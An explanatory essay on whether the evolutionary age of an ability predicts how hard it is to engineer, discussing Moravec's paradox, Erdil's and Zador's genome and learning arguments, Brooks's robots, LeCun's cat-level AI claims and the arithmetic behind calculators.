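# Using evolution and engineering to judge how hard a capability is to build

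## What does it mean to judge a capability's difficulty by its evolutionary age?

People who build or forecast artificial intelligence often have to guess how hard an ability will be to give to a machine before any machine has it. Animals already have many of these abilities, so biology is an obvious place to look for clues. One common approach is to judge by evolutionary age, on the reasoning that an ability that has been developing in animals for hundreds of millions of years is probably harder to build than one that appeared recently. Another is to look at how inventors fared when they tried to do something that nature already did, such as flying.

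Most adults would call long division harder than walking across a heap of rubble. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a simple demonstration of the difference, which the logicians Gurevich and Blass repeat in *On logic and generative AI* (2024). If you ask a friend who is strolling beside you to work out 23 × 78 in his head, he will almost certainly stop walking, because the calculation takes nearly all of the attention that walking had left free.

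Machines gained such abilities in the opposite order. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. So how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, and evolutionary history might be a better one. Economists already use it this way. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored about 19,000 job tasks from a US government database for how open they are to automation. One of his four criteria was how widely people differ in their performance, which he took as a sign that a skill evolved late. Management and science came out as the most exposed occupations, and construction, farming and maintenance as the least.

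### The age rule and the biology behind it

Members of a population differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. Individuals whose traits help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so those traits become more common. This process is called natural selection, and an individual's success at leaving surviving offspring is called its fitness. Selection pressure on a trait is how strongly differences in it affect the number of surviving offspring. It is high for a hawk's eyesight and presumably close to zero for a person's talent at long division. Natural selection is slow even under strong pressure. Erdil gives the example of bacteria in a laboratory, where a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can need hundreds of generations to spread through most of the population. Natural selection has no goal, so a phrase like "evolved design" is shorthand for an arrangement that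 works and that selection has kept.

Convergent evolution is the separate appearance of a similar trait in lineages that did not inherit it from a common ancestor. The octopus is the usual example. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) pointed out that its large brain and excellent eyes arose independently of ours, and that its optic nerve, unlike ours, joins the retina from behind, so it has no blind spot. Exaptation is the reuse of a trait for a purpose other than the one it was first selected for. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and people now use hands that evolved for grasping to write out long division.

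The trait age of an ability is how long ago it first appeared in the line of animals that leads to the species in question. The age rule is the claim that the longer an ability has been evolving, the harder it is to build into a machine. Spelled out, it is an inference in three steps:

1. The ability appeared long ago.
2. Natural selection has therefore had a long time to improve it, and the present version contains a great deal of accumulated design.
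3. Engineers who want a machine to match that version must rediscover the design or find a substitute for it, and this is hard.

A long evolutionary history improves a trait only if selection kept acting on it and a better version could evolve. The accumulated design makes a capability hard to engineer only if there is no easy way to build the capability without copying that design.

The first step can also be difficult, because someone has to decide what to date. Marvin Minsky's *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, his 1986 book on how minds work, separates three time scales that a theory of the mind has to cover: the billion years in which brains evolved, the weeks and months of infancy, and the centuries over which ideas grew. Long division as a written procedure belongs to the last of these and is a few centuries old. The capacity for deliberate reasoning that a pupil uses for it is far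 older. A rough sense of number may be older still, since by Moravec's account crows and ravens can take in quantities up to seven at a glance, against three or four for people. Each of these is a defensible age for "arithmetic". Walking is a tidier example partly because it doesn't have this problem.

### Moravec's paradox

The age rule grew out of a disappointment in robotics. By 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to such computers so that the programs could deal with the world directly. The roboticist Hans Moravec writes in *The Universal Robot* that the pure reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed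 completely.

Moravec had built such machines himself. Shakey, a robot built by the research institute SRI around 1970, needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene of clean walls and large smooth objects. The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels controlled by a mainframe computer, could get through a cluttered room, but Moravec reported that it moved a metre at a time and computed for about fifteen minutes before each move. Crossing a large room took five hours, as long as its batteries lasted.

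Moravec generalized from this experience in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Gurevich and Blass reprint. He wrote that it had proved comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast between reasoning and the basic skills of perception and movement is known as Moravec's paradox.

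Moravec's explanation was that for about a billion years, survival has often gone to the animal that could most quickly produce a correct action from unclear perceptions. The large sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold the results of that competition. Abstract thought, in his view, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, a thin layer that works only because the older machinery supports it. People are so good at seeing and moving that these difficult tasks look easy, while reasoning is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems so when people do it. Moravec later added that nobody had noticed this because every human being and most animals can perceive, which makes the skill look commonplace. Until computers arrived, people also had no competitor at reasoning, so they couldn't see how poor their own was.

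Minsky had reached a similar view from a similar project. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to build a robot at MIT that could play with children's blocks. As Minsky recounts in *Easy Things Are Hard* (1986), it took several years and hundreds of small programs, some to find the edges of a block, some to recognise the robot's own hand, and others to check by touch what the camera seemed to show. Even the rule that you should not take a block out of the tower to make the tower taller turned out to be complicated. Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best" and, in another passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, that people cannot trust their offhand judgments about which of their abilities are simple. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that "the hard problems are easy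 and the easy problems are hard". He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts well before those of gardeners or cooks.

These versions differ slightly. Minsky's is about awareness and would hold even if perception had evolved recently. Only Moravec's is about evolutionary age, which Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, also invoked with a timeline of life on Earth. Moravec offers his explanation "in hindsight", already knowing which tasks had gone badly, so the failures of the 1970s cannot count as a test that the age rule passed. In Gurevich and Blass's article, which is written as a dialogue, the student raises a different objection and refuses to accept that slow, deliberate thinking is easy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, goes further and disputes the observation itself.

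### Possible, soon, and harder than

Writers draw at least three different conclusions from the fact that evolution produced an ability, and they often run them together.

The most modest conclusion to draw from an evolved ability is that it is possible. A goat crossing a rockfall is an existence proof, a natural example which shows that something is physically possible without showing how hard it is to build. It shows that a body of a goat's weight, fueled by grass, can make the crossing, but not whether anybody can do the same with motors and steel, or what the attempt would cost. Hardly anyone disputes this use of evolution, and it doesn't depend on the trait's age, since a newly evolved ability would prove the point just as well as an old one.

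A bolder conclusion is that engineers could build the ability soon. The usual argument is that evolution is blind, so engineers, who can plan, should need far less time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have examined how strong this argument is. But people have also used the same kind of evidence to make the opposite forecast. In October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* ran the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to become a good flier if it began with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand if it began with none. Because human inventors had worse materials, the writer reasoned, a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years", but the Wright brothers flew that December.

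The writer imagined a bird that wants to fly and keeps trying until it can, which is not how natural selection works. The figures for birds are also far too short. The larger fault is how the writer converted evolution's time to human time, multiplying by a thousand when nothing about birds could have supplied that number. Moravec was more careful. When he forecast that computer hardware would match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in "less than fifty years", he took the target from evolution but not the date. He judged ordinary computers of the time to be about a million times too weak at perception and control of movement. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take forty. Anyone who doubts the forecast can dispute the trend or the estimate of the gap, and he said himself that the software was a separate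 question.

According to the age rule, the older of two abilities will usually be harder to build. The rule ranks abilities but gives no dates. It could be true even if engineers work a million times faster than evolution, provided they are faster by roughly the same factor for every ability. A stronger version makes difficulty proportional to age. On Moravec's figures of a billion years for perceiving and 100,000 years for reasoning, perceiving would then be ten thousand times as hard as reasoning, and it is not clear what that number would measure. The ranking is the version worth examining, because it predicts the order in which abilities will be built, and the history of AI can contradict those predictions.

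Trait age is the number of years since an ability first appeared, whereas the editorial writer was guessing how long the ability took to develop. An ancient ability can have developed quickly, in which case the two measures give opposite estimates of how hard it is to build.

### Four meanings of "hard"

"Hard" has several meanings in this argument. When researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging of domains, Melanie Mitchell asked in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), "Challenging for whom?" A task can be difficult for a person, slow to evolve, or take a lot of resources to engineer the first time or to run once the machine exists.

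Chess shows how far these measures can differ. People need talent and years of study to play it well. Yet it needed little evolution, since no animal was ever selected for chess and the reasoning it draws on is, by Moravec's estimate, less than 100,000 years old. It was hard to engineer the first time. Serious attempts at thinking machines began after the Second World War, and roughly four decades passed before Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that Moravec ranked among the top hundred players in the world. Today a strong chess program is easy to run and even to rebuild. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, observe that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest human player. They conclude that Carlsen is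 good at chess only by human standards, and that by any objective measure people are bad at it.

People can use chess to confirm or refute the age rule, depending on whether they judge its difficulty by how cheap a modern program is or by the forty years of work behind it.

Moravec himself mostly measured a capability's difficulty by how much computation it takes. He compared the edge and motion detection in the human retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, and estimated that a machine would need a billion computations per second to match the retina, about the power of a leading supercomputer of the 1980s. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated ten trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He put ordinary computers a million times ahead of people at arithmetic. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, an economic study of automation, still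 defines the paradox as the observation that sensorimotor tasks continue to need more computation than cognitive ones.

How hard a program is to run doesn't always match how hard it is to invent. It might need very little computing power but take fifty years to think of, or be simple to write but need a warehouse full of chips. The age rule, as people use it in forecasts, is about how hard something is to build the first time. Evidence about how hard it is to run is relevant only where a shortage of computing power held engineers back. Moravec believed this was largely the case in robotics, which is why he could move between the two senses of difficulty without much comment.

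### The analogy from engineering

The other kind of comparison starts with a finished machine and works back to its natural counterpart. The standard example is aeroplanes and birds, and another is cars and legs. People cite these pairs to show that engineers need not copy nature's design. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings and cars don't walk, so their inventors could ignore most of what selection built into a bird's shoulder or a horse's knee. If that holds generally, the age of a natural trait is a poor guide to how long the artificial version will take to build.

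The same pairs can support a more cautious reading. Gurevich and Blass point out that aeroplanes fly faster than birds, but that birds can land and take off almost anywhere. Whether engineers have "solved flight" therefore depends on which of these abilities the speaker has in mind.

Moravec faced the choice in practice when he sketched a general-purpose household robot. He expected the first generation to move on wheels because legs, despite their advantages on complicated ground, used too much power. A wheeled robot could manage rough ground and stairs if each wheel had about a metre of suspension travel and the robot lifted its wheels slowly as needed. Hitachi had already built a similar vehicle in the 1980s, with five steerable wheels on telescoping stalks. It climbed stairs by raising one wheel while it stood on the other four. A machine like that might get over the heap of rubble without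 legs, which would be enough for an engineer who only needs to reach the other side, but most of the work of matching the goat would remain.

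## Why might an older trait be harder to build?

People who defend the age rule give two reasons for it. First, natural selection has had longer to improve older abilities, so a machine has more to match. Second, newer abilities depend on older ones, so engineers must make a machine see and move before they can make it reason. Moravec believed both, but they lead to different forecasts. If older abilities are merely better developed, a machine could prove theorems long before it can clear a table, but if proving theorems depends on the abilities needed to clear a table, engineers would have to build those abilities first.

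### More time to improve

Erdil gives the most careful version of the argument from time. By his estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a human brain, and far more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. It doesn't have better ones for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Erdil asks which tasks the brain does unusually well, and he gives two conditions.

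An ability will run on highly optimised algorithms, supported by specialised organs such as eyes and ears, if it meets two conditions. It must be old, because selection works slowly, and differences in it must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection pressure stayed high throughout. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but the kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent.

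Erdil also openly assumes that there was a better design to find. If selection reached the best possible design early, the next hundred million years added nothing. Detecting faint light is a plausible example. The rod cells in the eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light there is, so selection could not make them sensitive to less light.

Much depends on this assumption, because an ancient and valuable ability can be easy to build if the problem is simple. Sensitivity to light, for example, is very old and matters enormously to most animals, yet a photocell that costs pennies has it too. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan lists judging the brightness of an image among the endless tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and that AI researchers ignore because they are dull.

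Erdil cites the fact that AI systems still do badly at some tasks as evidence that perception and movement are different. He calls this evidence suggestive but not decisive. It is also close to circular, because the long evolutionary history is meant to explain why machines do badly, and their bad results are then used as evidence that the long history achieved something. Independent evidence would have to come from biology, such as fossils or living species that show gaits or visual systems still improving after hundreds of millions of years.

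### The trouble with communication

Erdil offers a counterexample to Moravec's simpler version of the argument. Animals were signalling to one another long before there were people, yet computers can pass information to each other far faster than people can. If age alone determined how hard a trait is to build, communication should have been one of the hard problems.

Erdil argues that communication is old but faced little selection pressure. An animal born with a talent for sending more detailed messages gains almost nothing from it if the rest of its group can't understand them, so it leaves no more offspring than its neighbours. Because better communication helps only once others have it too, he thinks selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

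This is sensible up to a point, but it fits courtship badly, because in many species the quality of a male's display helps decide whether he mates, and the females are already paying attention. The example may also be explained with less biology. Two computers exchange data quickly because engineers designed both ends, agreed on a code in advance and connected them. A guest at a noisy party has to pick out one voice, work out the words and guess what the speaker meant. That is much closer to the problem animals faced, and it was not easy to build machines that could do it. Erdil's comparison is about bandwidth, which is only a small part of what an animal needs to communicate.

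His answer also risks making the age rule fit any result, because nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on communication among our ancestors. If an old ability turns out to be easy for machines, a defender of the rule can say that selection on it must have been weak, and if it turns out to be hard, that selection must have been strong. The rule can't help with forecasting unless forecasters can measure selection pressure before they know how well machines perform.

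### Differences between people

Erdil proposes such a measure, based on how much people differ in an ability. Strong selection over a long time removes the variants that do badly, which leaves people with similar levels of the ability. He thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, but he wouldn't expect them to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's.

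This would also explain why Moravec's paradox surprises people. They judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so chess looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil believes the true order is the reverse. He proposes that forecasters compare the typical person with the best people after equal training. The wider the gap, the sooner machines should take over the task. Schaal's index of job tasks relies on the same idea. Using this gap and the amount of available training data, Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and mathematical research before plumbing and surgery, an order that has largely held so far.

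The measure is hard to use because the size of the gap between people depends heavily on the scale, and no natural scale covers both running and chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an adult walking at an ordinary pace needs about nine, or four and a half times as long. If the same adult had four and a half times as much thinking time as a chess champion, he would still lose. Performance therefore seems to vary less in running than in chess, as Erdil would expect. But this compares a ratio of times with the result of a contest. If running were also scored by who wins, the champion would beat the walker every time too.

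Gymnastics poses another problem because it relies on the old abilities of movement and balance, yet hardly anyone could reach Olympic standard however long they trained. One explanation, which seems right, is that natural selection favoured walking and running, not somersaults on a beam. But this brings back the problem of deciding what to date. A plumber working under a sink with a wrench is using old abilities for a new purpose, and it isn't obvious whether his work should be classed with walking or with gymnastics.

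Practice also complicates the comparison. Nearly everyone has walked and talked every day since infancy, which is far more practice than almost anyone has had at chess. Erdil's condition of equal training deals with this in principle, but it is hard to apply because people don't wait until adulthood to start walking.

People may also be alike at something because they are all very bad at it. No one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second, so people don't differ observably at this, yet computers could do it decades ago. Erdil concedes that his measure doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many. It is most informative when people are both similar and visibly good at something, such as recognising faces or catching a falling cup.

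### What fits in a genome

The human genome, a person's complete set of DNA, is much too small to store the connections in a brain. Evolution therefore can't have worked in people like a training run in which each generation left those connections slightly better adjusted, which is what Moravec's billion years of stored experience suggests if taken literally. If it had, an engineer would have to repeat that run or find a substitute for it.

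The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, joined by about 100 trillion connections, or synapses. Erdil treats each synapse like a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that an artificial neural network stores. At one byte each, the synapses would hold 100 terabytes. He estimates that the genome holds 400 megabytes.

Erdil's figure is too low. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits, and 3 billion letters take 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Compression doesn't account for the difference. *Data compression for sequencing data*, a review of the software biologists use, describes a single genome stored at two bits per letter as almost incompressible. One of the strongest specialised programs it covers shrinks a genome about fivefold. If that is measured from the usual text file, which uses one byte per letter, the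 result is still about 600 megabytes. Allowing one bit per letter instead of two gives roughly Erdil's number.

Erdil adds that human genomes can be compressed to 4 megabytes because people share so much of their DNA. The review traces a figure of this size to a program that compressed the genome of James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. The program already had a reference human genome and a database of common variations, so it only had to store how Watson's genome differed from them. Most of the instructions for growing a brain must be in the DNA that everyone shares, so the relevant limit is 750 megabytes. Even that is generous, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Erdil notes that people share a significant portion of their genome with plants.

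The correction makes little difference to his argument, because 100 terabytes is still about 130,000 times as much as 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the same case five years earlier with a different calculation. As Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, worked it out, a genome that listed every connection would have to say which of 10¹¹ neurons each synapse leads to:

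- log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits for each synapse
- 37 bits × 10¹⁴ synapses = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

A mammal's genome doesn't have room to specify every synapse in its brain. Zador allows the genome at most about 1 gigabyte and calls this at least six orders of magnitude too small. His own numbers give a factor of about 460,000, which is slightly less than six orders of magnitude, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* does have room, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

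So what evolution could pass on to people was a set of rules for growing a brain, a way for that brain to learn, and some instincts. Erdil concludes that evolution is less like the training of a neural network than like a search for how to design and train one. The training itself happens in each person's lifetime. He estimates its size in FLOP, the usual unit for counting computation, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times per second on average, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30. This gives:

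- 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

By this reckoning, the brain is about as fast as a single H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022 for AI work. The estimate is rough. Moravec's figure for the whole brain is a tenth of Erdil's lowest, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate is at the top of Erdil's range. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil classes both his own argument and Kurzweil's as reasoning from first principles. The linguist Mark Liberman raises a more basic doubt in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). A synapse, together with the branching cells it joins, is much more complicated than a single parameter, and nobody is sure how much the extra complexity matters. But even if Erdil's total is a hundred times too low, reproducing a lifetime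 of learning would take far less computation than reproducing a billion years of evolution.

The size of the genome limits the "accumulated design" in the age rule. All the information that natural selection has stored in the genome for building a human being would take up slightly more space than a music CD. But a small amount of information can still be hard to find. A password of twenty random characters takes up only twenty bytes, and it is practically impossible to guess. The genome bottleneck argument therefore puts a limit on how much an engineer has to discover, but not on how long the discovery takes.

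### Skills that animals are born with

Zador uses the same arithmetic but reaches a conclusion that fits the age rule better. Erdil emphasises learning, but Zador points out that many animals have no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

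Being born competent is an advantage. Zador imagines a species that functions at 98% of its adult level from birth and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally good, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. He therefore thinks most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome rather than from clever learning. Natural selection shaped these rules over the lives of quadrillions of animals.

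An artificial network inherits nothing like this. Its training has to substitute for both evolution and childhood learning, which may be why it needs so many examples. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that learned from more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many.

This gives the age rule a mechanism, which the appeal to time alone lacks. The older and more instinctive a skill is, the more of the learning happened before the animal was born, and the more of it an engineer has to replace. It also suggests that the rule should fail where engineers can get enough data, because they can then replace evolution's share of the learning without understanding what evolution did. Erdil likewise says that AI should reach an ability early if it can train on far more data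 than a person sees in a lifetime.

The mechanism works only if a small genome can carry a particular skill as well as a general method for learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a network with 636,010 parameters to read handwritten digits. At the same time, they trained a second network with only 1,973 parameters, which represented the genome, to reproduce the connection strengths of the first. They then used the small network alone to generate a new large one. Before any training of its own, the new network read 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for one with random connections. When they cut the small network to 613 parameters, the large network it generated still read 79% correctly before training.

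They repeated the test with colour photographs. A network generated from a "genome" 92 times smaller started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. It then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level, which surprised the researchers. In a simulated running task, networks with random connections often ended up tumbling or sliding along on their backs, while those generated from a compressed "genome" ran normally from the first attempt.

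These results make Zador's view more plausible, but they don't show that it describes real brains. A mammal's genome would have to compress its brain's wiring by a factor of more than 100,000, and the best results in the experiment were in the low thousands, on a simple video game. The researchers also copied what each network had learned back into its "genome", which they acknowledge real animals can't do. The experiment also doesn't show how long natural selection would need to find such compact rules.

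The answer probably varies between skills and species. Zador accepts that people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, and that instinct and learning usually work together. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, for example, but have to learn whose faces they are.

### Building in the order that evolution did

Rodney Brooks based a research programme on the idea that newer abilities depend on older ones. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* gives a timeline of life on Earth that begins with single cells about 3.5 billion years ago and photosynthetic plants a billion years later. The first fish and other vertebrates arrived about 550 million years ago, insects 450 million years ago and mammals 250 million years ago. Human beings took roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, invented farming 19,000 years ago and began to write less than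 5,000 years ago. Because moving and sensing took most of this time to evolve, Brooks concluded that they were the hard part, and that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive.

Several of these dates are off by current estimates, but correcting them wouldn't change the overall shape. The problem is that the time a trait took to evolve may not measure how hard it is to build. By Brooks's own figures, about 84% of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrates appeared, and the era of seeing, swimming, running and flying animals takes up most of the remaining 16%. If time measures difficulty, the hardest steps were those that led from single cells to animals with bodies, yet no one thinks engineers must master photosynthesis before they can build a robot. The long intervals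 might also reflect luck, or an observation selection effect, rather than difficulty. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's own description of such a picture as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

Rodney Brooks built robots in layers. The lowest layer made a robot avoid obstacles, the next made it wander, and another made it explore. Each layer connected sensing directly to action and kept working when he added another on top, as he supposed evolution had added to older nervous systems. The robots coped well in real rooms, where many earlier machines had failed. But nobody has got such a robot to hold a conversation or prove a theorem by adding more layers.

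Zador's paper contains a more recent version of the argument, in which the first goal is an AI as intelligent as a mouse. Our vertebrate ancestors of 500 million years ago may have been about as intelligent as a shark. The basic plan of the neocortex, the part of the brain that much of human intelligence depends on, was in place when placental mammals appeared about 100 million years ago. Modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old, and Zador sees no evidence that their brains use any basic principle that a mouse's brain doesn't. He concludes that the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse.

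He may still be right about the distances. But he also wrote that AI could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, and that engineers would do well to try to match a mouse's abilities first. Engineers instead built machines that could talk and reason without having matched a mouse.

### LeCun's cat

The best-known defender of building animal abilities first is Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a February 2023 post, reproduced on Language Log, he wrote that before human-level AI "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI", and that the field was nowhere near either.

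A year later LeCun quantified the comparison. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, which makes about 1.6 trillion synapses. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, reportedly had eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or nearly 1.8 trillion. LeCun argued that if the two were about the same size and the cat still understood the world better, something conceptually big was missing. Liberman's doubts about equating synapses with parameters apply here too. He adds that "smart" covers many abilities, including some that cats lack, such as summarising the news.

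LeCun has kept to this position as the models have improved. He told an audience at Columbia University that many animals can plan down to their basic movements and that language models cannot (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In April 2026 he called the systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). He thinks they need a world model, a system that predicts the state of the world after a given action, so that a machine can compare possible actions before it chooses one. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build such models, so he is also describing its product. He said that within five years the field might, at the very best, be on a good path to human intelligence.

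LeCun's claim about cats can mean two things. If "human-level" covers everything people can do, including handling objects, then a machine that is worse than a cat in the physical world is by definition not human-level. But that doesn't show which abilities have to come first. The more interesting reading is that a machine can't reason or plan as well as a person until it understands the physical world as well as a cat does. LeCun seems to mean this too, since he regards language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human intelligence.

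A recent result in mathematics counts heavily against the more interesting claim, at least in its general form. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas of it. Alpöge guided the work, but Claude did much of it despite never having walked or hunted.

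When Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied on November 22 with a list of what was still missing, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and car makers have billions of hours of data. He also said no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and added, "And let's not talk about cats." One user answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Another pointed out that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers, whatever one called them.

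LeCun's examples are good evidence that machines need far more data than people to learn physical skills, as Erdil and Zador would expect of skills with a long evolutionary history, but they are not evidence that reasoning depends on those skills. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone built a level-5 self-driving car, that would fit the argument from time very well, and it would be nearly the opposite of what one would expect if cat-level abilities had to come first.

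LeCun's own work offers a way to reconcile the two. In a paper, he, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the skills that come most naturally to people are those that were most critical for survival, which need not be the simplest. Human ancestors needed neither number theory nor chess, so a machine could surpass people at number theory without understanding anything about cups or staircases. But this is the argument from time again, and it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that machines need a cat's abilities first.

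Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox but offers a better defence of the dependence claim. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. Symbolic programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and failed in the open world, where reasoning needs common sense. Computer-checkable mathematics is also a closed domain. Understanding AI likewise raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. So the proof shows that some very difficult reasoning, but not necessarily all reasoning, can do without a cat's abilities.

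### Getting the older abilities second-hand

Another possible explanation for how language models came to reason without bodies is that the people who wrote their training text had bodies. Those people had dropped glasses, carried shopping upstairs and burned their fingers, and their writing is full of what they learned. A model that trains on millions of sentences about glasses falling and breaking can learn that glass is fragile without holding any. If so, reasoning may still depend on knowledge gained through older abilities, but a machine can get much of that knowledge from people instead of from its own experience.

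LeCun thinks text carries too little information. In a July 2026 talk described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through her eyes, or one to two megabytes per waking second. Video is far more repetitive than text, but LeCun considers the repetition useful because it is how children learn about gravity and motion without anyone labelling what they see.

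Counting bytes doesn't settle the matter, because most of what a child sees in a minute is the same as what she saw the minute before, while a writer keeps only the little that seemed worth telling. A page about how bridges fail may contain more usable physics than a week of looking at a bridge. But writers most reliably leave out what every reader already knows how to do. Few people have ever described how tightly to hold a wet glass, and most couldn't if they tried. Learning about the world from text should therefore work well for reasoning about the physical world and badly for acting in it, which is roughly the pattern LeCun complains about.

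For a forecaster, whether engineers have to build older abilities before they can build reasoning matters more than whether reasoning depends on those abilities. The older abilities had to evolve first because there was nobody to copy from, but engineers could start from what people had already written. LeCun's company is now training models on video, and he says they can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. If models of this kind plan and reason better than models trained mainly on text, that would be the best evidence so far for his claim about the cat.

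## What does the calculator show?

LeCun's cat stands for old abilities that machines still lack. The calculator stands for the opposite case: arithmetic is a recent human ability that machines have had for a long time. Babylonian scribes were using multiplication tables about 4,000 years ago, which is very recent on the scale of evolution. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers and sometimes get it wrong, while a calculator that costs a few dollars gets it right.

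The age rule gets the order right in this case, since machines could multiply long before they could find a cat in a photograph. But the calculator is much weaker evidence for the rule's explanation of that order.

### Three hundred small steps

To multiply two ten-digit numbers by the school method, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 single-digit products. Every product is in a multiplication table with 100 entries. Carrying and adding up the ten rows takes roughly 200 more small additions. The rules are short, they cover every number anyone could write down, and a person could follow them without knowing what a number is.

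People do badly at multiplying long numbers partly because it takes so many steps. Someone who gets each of the 300 steps right 99% of the time will get all of them right in only about one attempt in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A device that makes no mistakes on individual digits will get the product right however long the numbers are.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, counted the cases a small language model has to get right to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a picture of a sheet. At each step the model sees only three cells of the sheet, so it can meet only a limited number of situations. Column addition has 242 of them, because each of two rows can hold one of ten digits or a blank, with or without a carry (11 × 11 × 2). Subtraction, long multiplication, long division and square roots bring the total to 2,446. Mohsenvand proved that a model that handles all of these correctly will be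 right on numbers of any length, provided the ordinary program that moves it around the sheet is also correct. Checking every case took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

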